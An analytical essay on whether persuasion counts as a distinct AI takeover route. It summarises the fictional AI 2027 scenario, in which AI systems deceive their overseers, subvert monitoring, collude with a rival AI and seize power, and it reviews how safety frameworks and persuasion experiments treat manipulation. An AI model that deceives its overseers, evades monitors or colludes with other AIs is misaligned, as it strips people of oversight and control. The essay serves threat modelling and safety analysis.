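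Unlike the other needs, the need to influence people doesn't go away. People have to do every job that the AI can't do itself, so an AI without robots needs electricians who keep coming to work. This argument extends the enabler view from extinction to takeover, but RAND didn't test that extension. The exception is an AI that already has enough robots and weapons to use force, which could ignore what people believe.

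The same reasoning partly supports the view that command over people is itself power, since obedient people could take the place of both machinery and maintenance.

### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes an AI takeover that involves persuasion and ends with weapons. In the story, AI systems do most of the research at an American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own, and the company's safety researchers have circumstantial evidence that it is working against them. The story has two endings from this point, and in the "race" ending the company carries on despite this evidence.

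| Date in the story | Who persuades or deceives whom | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Executives and less worried researchers tell an oversight committee that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it |
| After the vote | Agent-4 tells the safety researchers that its work is too complicated for them to understand | It designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 |
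| November 2027 | Agent-5 arranges for the committee to see reassuring evidence and no alarming evidence | The committee gives it more autonomy, including in lobbying and defence research |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders talk the president out of a treaty with China to pause AI development | The race continues |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 slants its advice to senior officials and trades favours among them | It gradually entrenches its power in the government |
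| 2028 | Agent-5 presents a safety case showing that it would always refuse malicious requests | OpenBrain releases it to the public |
| 2028 | Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing | The US military takes humans out of the loop, and both countries build robot factories |
| 2029 | The AIs propose a peace deal in which one jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both | Consensus-1 inherits the AIs' goals and has no rival |
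| 2030 | Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live | It later releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors |

Until the killing starts, almost every important step needs a person's agreement. Sometimes humans do the persuading. Executives win the committee vote and company leaders win over the president, and Agent-4 and Agent-5 benefit both times. The story's other ending, in which humans stay in control, branches off from the committee vote, which two members could have reversed by changing sides.

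The AIs in the story use many capabilities besides persuasion. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and helps to subvert the systems meant to monitor its successor. It works out how its own mind functions and uses that knowledge to build a more capable one. Agent-5 secretly makes a deal with DeepCent-2, its Chinese counterpart. By the end of 2028, the new factories are producing a million robots a month. The story fits all four of TakeOverBench's scenarios, which are weapons, persuasion, self-improvement and collusion.

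AI 2027 supports more than one answer about which step in the takeover is decisive, so naming the route after that step doesn't settle how to classify it. The story says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point Agent-5 has the trust of senior officials but no robot army, which makes the takeover persuasion-led. But AI 2027's own summary says that everything seems to be going well until the AIs have enough "hard power" to disempower humanity. That puts the decisive step in 2028 or 2029, with the factories and drones, and makes the takeover weapons-led.

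The two passages are consistent if humans had no realistic chance of refusing the robots after December 2027. As with Friendlyface, that depends on what people would have done, and we can't tell from the story because nobody in power tries to break free. Either heading would leave out much of what a defender would want to know.

The persuasion in AI 2027 is also less impressive than the table might suggest. AI 2027 expresses doubt that even a superintelligence could convince any human of anything, and its plot avoids relying on that ability. Agent-5 does ordinary office politics and lobbying. AI 2027 says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and that the story, if anything, underestimates what a superhuman persuader could do. Agent-5 succeeds because its advice is better and faster than anyone else's, because officials are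 busy worrying about China and jobs, and because most of them already wanted to use it.

This fits the enabler view quite well. Persuasion matters at nearly every stage of the story, but it works mostly because the AI is useful and its users are in a race. A typical lobbyist's skills would not have got Agent-5 into the Pentagon if it had not been useful, though without persuasion somebody might have asked harder questions about the Chinese weapons.

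The story is limited evidence of what a real AI would do. Its writers compare their task to predicting the moves of a chess player much better than themselves. They report that writing the scenario and running tabletop exercises forced them to be concrete, and when they were, they kept finding people whose agreement the AI needed. Other writers might have found a path that depended on fewer people.

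### Whether the argument proves too much

One objection to the enabler view is that if persuasion should lose its separate entry because every route uses it, other capabilities should lose theirs too. An AI would need to plan in any takeover. Hacking is nearly as versatile, and even TakeOverBench's persuasion scenario requires it. Yet nearly everyone keeps cyberattack on the list of routes, although few people want planning there.

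Hacking can serve persuasion. In 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic National Committee and of the email account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. According to the indictment, the officers released stolen documents through a website and an invented online persona, and passed many more to WikiLeaks. The break-ins supplied material that might change what voters thought, but gave Russia no control over any part of the American government. People still dispute how much difference the material made. The hackers also used manipulation to get into Podesta's account, by sending a fake security warning.

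An AI could use the same method on a smaller audience by reading officials' private messages to learn which argument would persuade each of them, or to find something to blackmail them with. RAND's "hard" disinformation could also combine hacking with deception. For example, an AI could break into an early-warning network and insert false missile tracks to deceive a commander.

Other abilities help one another just as much as persuasion helps them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with a social manipulation superpower could get human researchers to make it more intelligent. An AI with only ordinary social skills could probably do the same if it had a lot of money, which it could get through hacking or business. By the enabler argument, none of Bostrom's six superpowers would count as a separate route.

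Someone who holds the enabler view could accept this and name no route after a capability. Bostrom's scenario is divided into phases and RAND's are named after physical threats, so neither needs an entry for persuasion or hacking. This is consistent, but a list of only phases or weapons has no obvious place for a scenario in which an AI gains power by taking over the computers that run banks, power grids and armies.

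The alternative is to name each route after its decisive step and use "cyberattack" only for scenarios in which a cyberattack is that step. Persuasion would then have to be treated the same way, so the objection succeeds on this point. The enabler argument shows that persuasion belongs inside the other scenarios, but it doesn't settle whether there should also be a persuasion-led scenario.

Planning differs from hacking and persuasion because a plan achieves nothing until someone or something carries it out. It is therefore hard to imagine a takeover in which planning was the decisive step. Hacking and persuasion both act on the machines or people that hold power.

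The objection also does not account for the difference between saying that every route uses persuasion and saying that an AI would fail without it. RAND's list of requirements leaves out planning, even though secretly manufacturing hundreds of megatons of gas would require it. Presumably the researchers assumed that any AI able to attempt this could plan, but they did not assume that it could persuade people. An AI could excel at chemistry and still be bad at getting people to help it, or people could be too wary to listen. A weapons scenario that never mentions persuasion would leave out these reasons the plot might fail.

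## Leaving persuasion out or listing it twice: company frameworks and the EU code

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Many of the harms in these frameworks come from people misusing a model rather than from an AI takeover. But as with lists of takeover scenarios, the companies have to decide where persuasion belongs. This decision matters because a model that crosses a framework's threshold may need extra safeguards before release.

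OpenAI gave persuasion its own category in 2023, removed that category in 2025, and published a second framework in 2026 that includes "harmful manipulation". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists persuasion twice, as a capability and as a risk.

### Persuasion as a tripwire

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had four levels. For persuasion, OpenAI defined them by comparing what a model could produce with what people already write and say:

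- low: as persuasive as a low-quality article
- medium: as persuasive as typical human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a random person
- high: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", apparently someone who can shift opinion across a whole country
- critical: persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest

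OpenAI chose this comparison because strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own skill level for almost nothing. Even a model rated medium would give scammers and political campaigns the equivalent of a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. One rated critical would be a weapon for controlling nation states and extracting secrets.

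OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or lower in every category once safeguards were in place, and to keep developing only those that scored high or lower.

OpenAI could give persuasion its own category without seeing it as a separate route to catastrophe. It expected the categories to interact, and it called them a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. It also put its tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion. A separate category is compatible with the enabler view, since a jump in persuasiveness could make several kinds of scenario more likely at once, and a developer would want to know about it early.

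### OpenAI's reasons for removing it

In April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a capability now has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability would cause severe harm
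- measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage
- net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It referred to the definition of severe harm but didn't go through the five criteria one by one.

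OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the source of AI-generated content. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to handle persuasion instead by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, setting rules for how its models behave, and investigating misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

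There are good reasons for this. A voter who sees a fake video usually can't tell which company's model made it, so an industry-wide labelling rule may protect that voter better than one company's tests. OpenAI also said it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. An influence campaign can do real damage while causing far fewer than thousands of deaths.

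Persuasion is also hard to test before release. An anonymous AI safety researcher not affiliated with OpenAI made this point to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, and thought it reasonable to rely on terms of service instead. The researcher added that persuasion is a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. As an example of persuasion doing good, Goldman and Kahn cite a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that talking to a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories. A limit on how persuasive models may be would also limit this benefit.

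OpenAI kept some of what had been under the old heading. The second version has "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but that OpenAI still wants to study. One of these, "long-range autonomy", is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including any social engineering it requires. Another, "undermining safeguards", includes deception. If a model has either ability and also reaches a high level in a tracked category, OpenAI asks for additional evidence that its safeguards will hold.

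The result is close to the enabler view, although OpenAI didn't describe it that way. The framework counts persuasion only when it helps a model with hacking or with getting around its safeguards. An AI that gained power just by becoming a cabinet's most trusted adviser, for instance, would not cross any of the framework's thresholds.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Several critics told Goldman and Kahn that the removal was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, noted that language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology feared a trend of companies no longer prioritising risks just as AI systems come close to posing them.

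In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised the objection most relevant to takeover. He had thought the persuasion category was one of the best things about the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked one. He accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion. But he didn't see how it could respond, even with warning, to a model at the old critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. He thought the same was probably true of the high level.

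Mowshowitz suspected that the real reason for the removal was the fifth criterion, which OpenAI had adapted from a framework by Meta. He saw some sense in the criterion, since a company has less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But he argued that persuasion may not work like that, because people who could stop it "would be persuaded not to". An AI at the critical level could presumably convince its testers that it was below that level, and it might convince other AI systems too. He expected this problem to begin well below the critical level.

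This is a strong reply to the fifth criterion. Barnes similarly wrote that whoever controls persuasive systems could take over the effort to make AI truthful. But Mowshowitz was guessing about OpenAI's reasoning, and OpenAI did mention the definition of severe harm, which is a different obstacle.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts deaths, injuries and economic damage, and a takeover by persuasion might at first cause very little of any of these. In *A Friendly Face*, for example, officials value the AI for what it does for the economy. The harm might not count as severe until long after people had lost the ability to reverse it.

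OpenAI does consider some threats to human control. It tracks AI self-improvement because AI could advance too quickly for the company to oversee its systems, even though progress in AI research doesn't injure anyone directly. OpenAI could have made the same argument about a model that can persuade its overseers to stop overseeing it.

The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a better reason for leaving it out of the tracked categories, and Mowshowitz doesn't really answer it. To show that a model had reached the old critical level, testers would have to let it try to make people act against their own interests. It's even less clear how they would compare a model with someone who can change a whole country. But OpenAI created the research categories partly for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. The difficulty explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why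 it didn't at least move persuasion to the research categories, as it did with nuclear and radiological capabilities.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. A test of persuasion could not have led to the same finding, because persuasion is not a tracked category in the second version of the framework and has no levels for a model to reach.

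### Manipulation returns without tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet the requirements of a California law on frontier AI and of the EU code. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation".

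OpenAI doesn't say which of the two sets of rules led it to include manipulation, but the EU code has the same four headings, and OpenAI's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN threats follow the code almost word for word. So manipulation seems to have returned because of European regulation rather than because OpenAI became more worried about it. The new document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

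For each of the other three risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing before release.

For influence campaigns this is reasonable. A laboratory test can show that a model writes convincing posts, but not that 500 accounts run by the same people are publishing them. A company that monitors its users has some chance of detecting that.

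Monitoring after release is much less useful against an AI that is manipulating people for its own purposes. If thousands of users ask for political posts, an investigator can look for a pattern, but a model that slants its advice to one minister may do nothing that looks like misuse. The persuasion could also be over before the model is released. In AI 2027, Agent-5 wins over OpenBrain's oversight committee in November 2027, and the public doesn't get access to it until the following year.

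OpenAI's definition of manipulation also focuses on the public. Its examples are influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate opinion or undermine democracy. Unlike the EU code, it doesn't mention "high-stakes decision-makers", who are the targets of most of the important persuasion in *A Friendly Face* and AI 2027.

Some of what is missing appears under loss of control. There, the tiers depend partly on a model's ability to deceive:

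- In tier 1, the model deceives only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to.
- In tier 2, it can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of test, including monitors that read its reasoning.
- In tier 3, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except for the parts about self-improvement. The tiers measure whether a model can hide what it is doing, which is only part of manipulation. Agent-5 might reach tier 3 because its overseers can't see its plans, but the tiers don't measure whether it could persuade a committee to give it more authority.

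OpenAI's definition of loss of control also includes an AI acting on its own in ways that would count as extortion if a person did it. Blackmail is manipulation by pressure, yet a model that blackmails an official on its own initiative comes under loss of control. If a user does it with a model's help, the case might come under harmful manipulation or under no heading at all. In effect, OpenAI sorts at least some manipulation by who is responsible for it, which is sensible but leaves the manipulation heading mainly for human campaigns.

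### Source and risk in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is structured differently, with influence over people appearing in two of the lists in its safety chapter. That chapter is for companies whose models could create systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced general-purpose models to areas such as public health, security, fundamental rights or society.

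Appendix 1.3 lists sources of risk, which the code defines as factors that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". The 37 entries are 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of a model, and 13 other factors, such as the model's access to tools and the number of its users. The capabilities include those "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive". The tendencies include using capabilities harmfully, with manipulation and deception as the examples, so the code distinguishes being able to manipulate people from being inclined to.

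Appendix 1.4 of the code lists four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting what people believe or do as part of a strategy, whether the targets are whole populations or a few people who make important decisions. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

A source is something that could help to cause harm, and a risk is the harm that might result. A model's ability to win people's trust is a source. It could help to distort an election or to get an engineer to let the model out of its secure environment. In the code, the same ability can therefore lead to manipulation, loss of control or a cyberattack.

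A company has different duties for sources of systemic risk than for the risks themselves. It uses the sources when it looks for systemic risks beyond the four on the list. It identifies possible risks, analyses what could give rise to each, and decides which are systemic. It doesn't have to set a limit on persuasion merely because persuasion is a source.

The four listed risks are compulsory for every company that signs, whatever its own analysis suggests. For each one, the company has to:

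- write scenarios in which the harm could occur
- test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm
- define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
- decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error
- hold back, restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is not acceptable, and add safeguards before going ahead
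- continue to monitor the model once it is on the market

Listing persuasion twice has some of the advantages of both views. Naming manipulation as a risk makes someone at each company responsible for it, which is what supporters of a separate route wanted. Since persuasion is also listed as a source of risk, companies are supposed to consider it when they think about other kinds of harm, as supporters of the enabler view recommend.

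The code also puts cyberattack and CBRN weapons in both lists. Long-term planning and the ability to automate AI research appear only as sources. This fits the earlier argument that persuasion and hacking can each be the decisive step in a takeover while planning can't. But the code doesn't contain that argument, and it isn't meant as a list of takeover routes.

The main weakness is that listing persuasion as a source of risk may have little effect. A company can note all 37 sources and do nothing specific about most of them. For the four compulsory risks, the link to the sources is also indirect. The company must use what it learned while identifying risks, and its margin for error must allow for later changes in the sources, such as a model becoming more capable. The code names deception as one way control could be lost, but it doesn't require every loss-of-control scenario to consider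 whether the model could persuade its overseers.

A company could also count the same takeover twice, once as harmful manipulation and once as loss of control, because the code requires it to judge its overall risk as well as each risk separately.

### From the text to actual tests

Companies must comply with the EU's AI Act, but following the code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, though companies may choose another. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand information about a model or order its recall.

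Manipulation could easily have ended up with a weaker status. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the code had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, Goldman and Kahn reported. The final version, three months later, made assessing harmful manipulation compulsory.

Even so, the European Partnership for Democracy (2025) found the wording too abstract to act on. It wanted the code to name specific threats to elections, such as faked voice calls that discourage people from voting. Naming these threats would make them easier to test for, but a list of election threats would be even less likely to cover an AI that manipulates its own developers.

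The code is stricter about manipulation than OpenAI's new framework. It requires measurable tiers for the four risks it names, including manipulation, and allows alternatives only for risks that companies identify themselves. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation, which on the face of it doesn't meet this requirement. However, OpenAI describes its document as a public summary, and companies have to give the EU's AI Office their complete frameworks, so the complete version may contain unpublished tiers.

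Other companies besides OpenAI are also unsure how to do this. Companies that signed the code have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. At its third meeting, in March 2026, members discussed what a realistic manipulation scenario would look like. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* mentions chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content as possible settings. The scenarios are supposed to guide the design of tests, but the taskforce left the details for later, so eight months after the code appeared, companies were still working out what to test for.

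All three settings involve a model influencing its users or the public. Companies could also write scenarios in which a model influences their own staff. For example, a model might advise the safety team on whether a new version is ready while having an incentive to get it approved.

At the fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how companies could use information about their models' behaviour in the real world. According to CADE's summary, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, this information could complement tests before release. For manipulation, OpenAI goes further and thinks monitoring may be better than those tests.

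### Google DeepMind's cross-cutting risk

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026, the newest listed on the company's page *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

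This framework divides risks into two groups. One is misuse, which covers CBRN threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other combines misalignment with the ability to do machine-learning research.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It is still more than OpenAI has published on manipulation since 2025, because it gives testers something to look for, but they would need to know which contexts count and how much change is substantial.

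Google DeepMind describes the ability to do AI research as a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" that could lead to severe harm in several ways, including misuse and misalignment. People who hold the enabler view make nearly the same claim about persuasion. A user could use a persuasive model to swing an election, and a misaligned model could use the same skill on the people who oversee it. Yet the framework lists manipulation only under misuse and doesn't explain why it treats the two capabilities differently.

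One possible explanation is that research ability leads to other abilities. Google DeepMind warns that a model able to replace any of its research teams could help someone quickly reach much more powerful capabilities. Being persuasive, by contrast, doesn't make a model better at chemistry. This is a good reason to guard research ability more closely, and Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft for models that have it.

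Another is that manipulation works more slowly. Google DeepMind mentions the "lower velocity" of the harm, and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. That is plausible for propaganda, which journalists and rival parties can see and answer, but less so for an AI that influences a few officials in private, because outsiders may not know it is happening.

The available evidence may also have played a part. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which introduced Google DeepMind's experiments on the subject, focused on the concern that people might misuse AI to manipulate others. Researchers can study such misuse with current models more easily than they can study an AI with its own aims.

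Google DeepMind lists both manipulation and cyberattack only under misuse, although a misaligned AI could use hacking in many ways. This grouping affects when the company requires a review of its safeguards. For misuse, it requires one only before releasing a model outside Google. For research ability and misalignment, it also requires one before high-risk uses inside the company. A very manipulative model used only by Google's employees would therefore not need a review on account of its manipulation, even if it was advising the people responsible for safety.

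A separate threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" might cover such a model. It applies when a model understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Persuading a supervisor to ignore a violation is one way to get around oversight, but the definition doesn't mention it. Google DeepMind could add persuasion of overseers to that threshold and leave the rest of manipulation under misuse.

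OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only two of the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published frameworks. Their documents and the EU code still cover a wide range of answers:

| Document | Where persuasion or manipulation appears | Threshold | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first Preparedness Framework (2023) | A tracked category, including tests of deception and social engineering | Four levels | Release only models at medium or below, after safeguards |
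| OpenAI, second Preparedness Framework (2025) | No entry of its own; social engineering and deception appear in two research categories | None | Restrict political uses and investigate misuse |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | A risk, with ability to deceive also counted under loss of control | None for manipulation; three tiers for loss of control | Monitor mainly after release |
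| European Commission, code of practice (2025) | Both a source of risk and a risk, with deception also named under loss of control | Measurable tiers, which each company sets | Test the model, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (2026) | A misuse risk | One exploratory level | Review safeguards before external release |

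## Whether persuasion alone could win lasting power

If an AI could never win lasting power through persuasion alone, there would be no separate persuasion-led route, however much persuasion helped in other scenarios. Here "alone" means that the AI wins because people do what it wants, before it controls weapons or computer systems that it could use to force them. The AI would still need other abilities, as it would on every route.

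To win lasting power through persuasion alone, an AI would have to change what people think, get them to act on their new views, get enough of them to act together, turn their support into office or command, and then make its position permanent. Researchers have measured the early steps in detail, but there is almost no direct evidence about the final ones.

### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments therefore measured stated attitudes, and nobody had to act on them. On average, people who talked to the AI ended up 9.4 points closer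 to its side than people who had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

- Later training made the biggest difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently in the final stages, were 3.5 points apart.
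- Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.
- Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- Information about the participant, such as age and political views, added only 0.4 points on average.

An AI that combined the best of these would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

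*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that telling models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less so, which suggests that the best method may depend on the model. The chatbots were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On one immigration policy, a chat raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, while a short video raised it by 13.5.

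A video can't respond to the viewer, so it is a fairly weak benchmark. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who were trying hard to win, most of them for prizes of up to £1,000. Each participant discussed one of ten British policies by text and wasn't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
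|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and had about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Most of the same debaters, after coaching | Another 8 hours, practising with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

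The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The result is superhuman, but it doesn't show unusual insight into people. The advantage may not carry over to a meeting or a phone call, where everyone talks at much the same speed.

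Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. An AI that relied on changed opinions would have to keep renewing them. It could easily talk to the same people again, but these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

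### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

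These are large effects, but they don't show that people acted because the AI had changed their minds. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Making factual arguments about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the cause, but it got signatures mostly from people who already did.

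An AI attempting a takeover might therefore do better to look for people who already want something than to convert its opponents. That fits the plan in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, where the AI backs people who are already ambitious, but it fits less well with scenarios in which an AI talks its overseers out of their objections.

The comparison with human experts also included a test of whether persuasion changed what people did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children and an AI each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers' persuasion nor the AI's had a detectable effect on donations.

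*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) is closer to what people fear, because the AI had a hidden goal. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer participants towards a policy, an investment fund or a food supplement. A comparison group read cards with arguments for the same side. The researchers measured participants' beliefs and choices, such as whether to sign a petition or risk some bonus money. Google DeepMind uses this method to test whether its models reach the manipulation threshold in its safety framework.

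The results depended heavily on the subject. Among people who had preferred the other fund, nearly two-thirds switched after talking to the AI, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. On political questions, about 40% agreed to sign a petition for the AI's side, compared with 34% with the cards. There was no clear effect on donations. On supplements, the AI changed more minds than the cards only when the researchers had told it to manipulate people.

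Asking the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, usually made little difference to its effect on people. These tactics appeared in 30% of its replies when the researchers asked for them and in 9% when they didn't. People who saw appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to go along with the AI.

All these actions required little of participants. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donations were small. A takeover would need some people to risk their careers or their freedom, and researchers can't ethically try to make participants do that. King, introducing the DeepMind study, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The experiments support the link from conversation to action, but only for actions this small.

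### From separate actions to a movement

In each of these experiments, a participant talked privately with one persuader. Akbulut and colleagues note that their study only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. None of the experiments shows an AI getting people to act together.

Coordination is harder than getting many people to do the same thing. Followers have to do different jobs at the right time, keep going for months or years, and believe that others will act too. An AI could help by giving everyone instructions at once, though that relies as much on planning as on persuasion. It could also tell each follower what they most wanted to hear, but followers who talked to each other might notice the contradictions.

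The closest real evidence comes from political campaigns, some of which reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. But a campaign already has a candidate, staff and money, and helping an organisation that people built is much easier than creating one whose members don't know who they are working for.

### Close votes and lopsided ones

Elections turn many small acts into office without much coordination. What a persuader can achieve depends on how many voters it reaches and on how many of those change sides:

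V′ = V + r × d

Here V is the candidate's share of the vote without the AI, r is the share of voters the AI reaches, and d is the net share of those voters who switch to the candidate.

Suppose a million people vote in a two-candidate election. The AI talks to half of them just before election day, and a net 3% of those switch to the candidate it supports. That is 15,000 votes, enough to raise a candidate from 49% to 50.5% and win the election, but a candidate who would have got 40% still loses with 41.5%.

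| What the AI does | Candidate starting at 49% | Candidate starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches half the voters just before the vote | 50.5%, wins | 41.5%, loses |
| Reaches half a month earlier, and a third of the effect lasts | 49.5%, loses | 40.5%, loses |
| Reaches every voter just before the vote | 52%, wins | 43%, loses |

To win the lopsided election, the AI would have to reach everyone and get more than one voter in ten to switch.

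Even 3% may be too high. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) give less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising changes the vote. They were commenting on an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris.

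A voter who moves four points on a scale usually still votes the same way, so these numbers can't simply replace the 3% in the example. But they suggest that people change their choice of president less readily than their views on a particular policy. An AI would have more influence on questions that voters care less about than on who governs them.

Still, an AI that could reliably add a point or two to a candidate's vote share would win some elections, and it could support candidates in many races. Its winning candidates would hold office for a limited term, and the AI would have to make sure they did what it wanted.

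### Rival persuaders and public resistance

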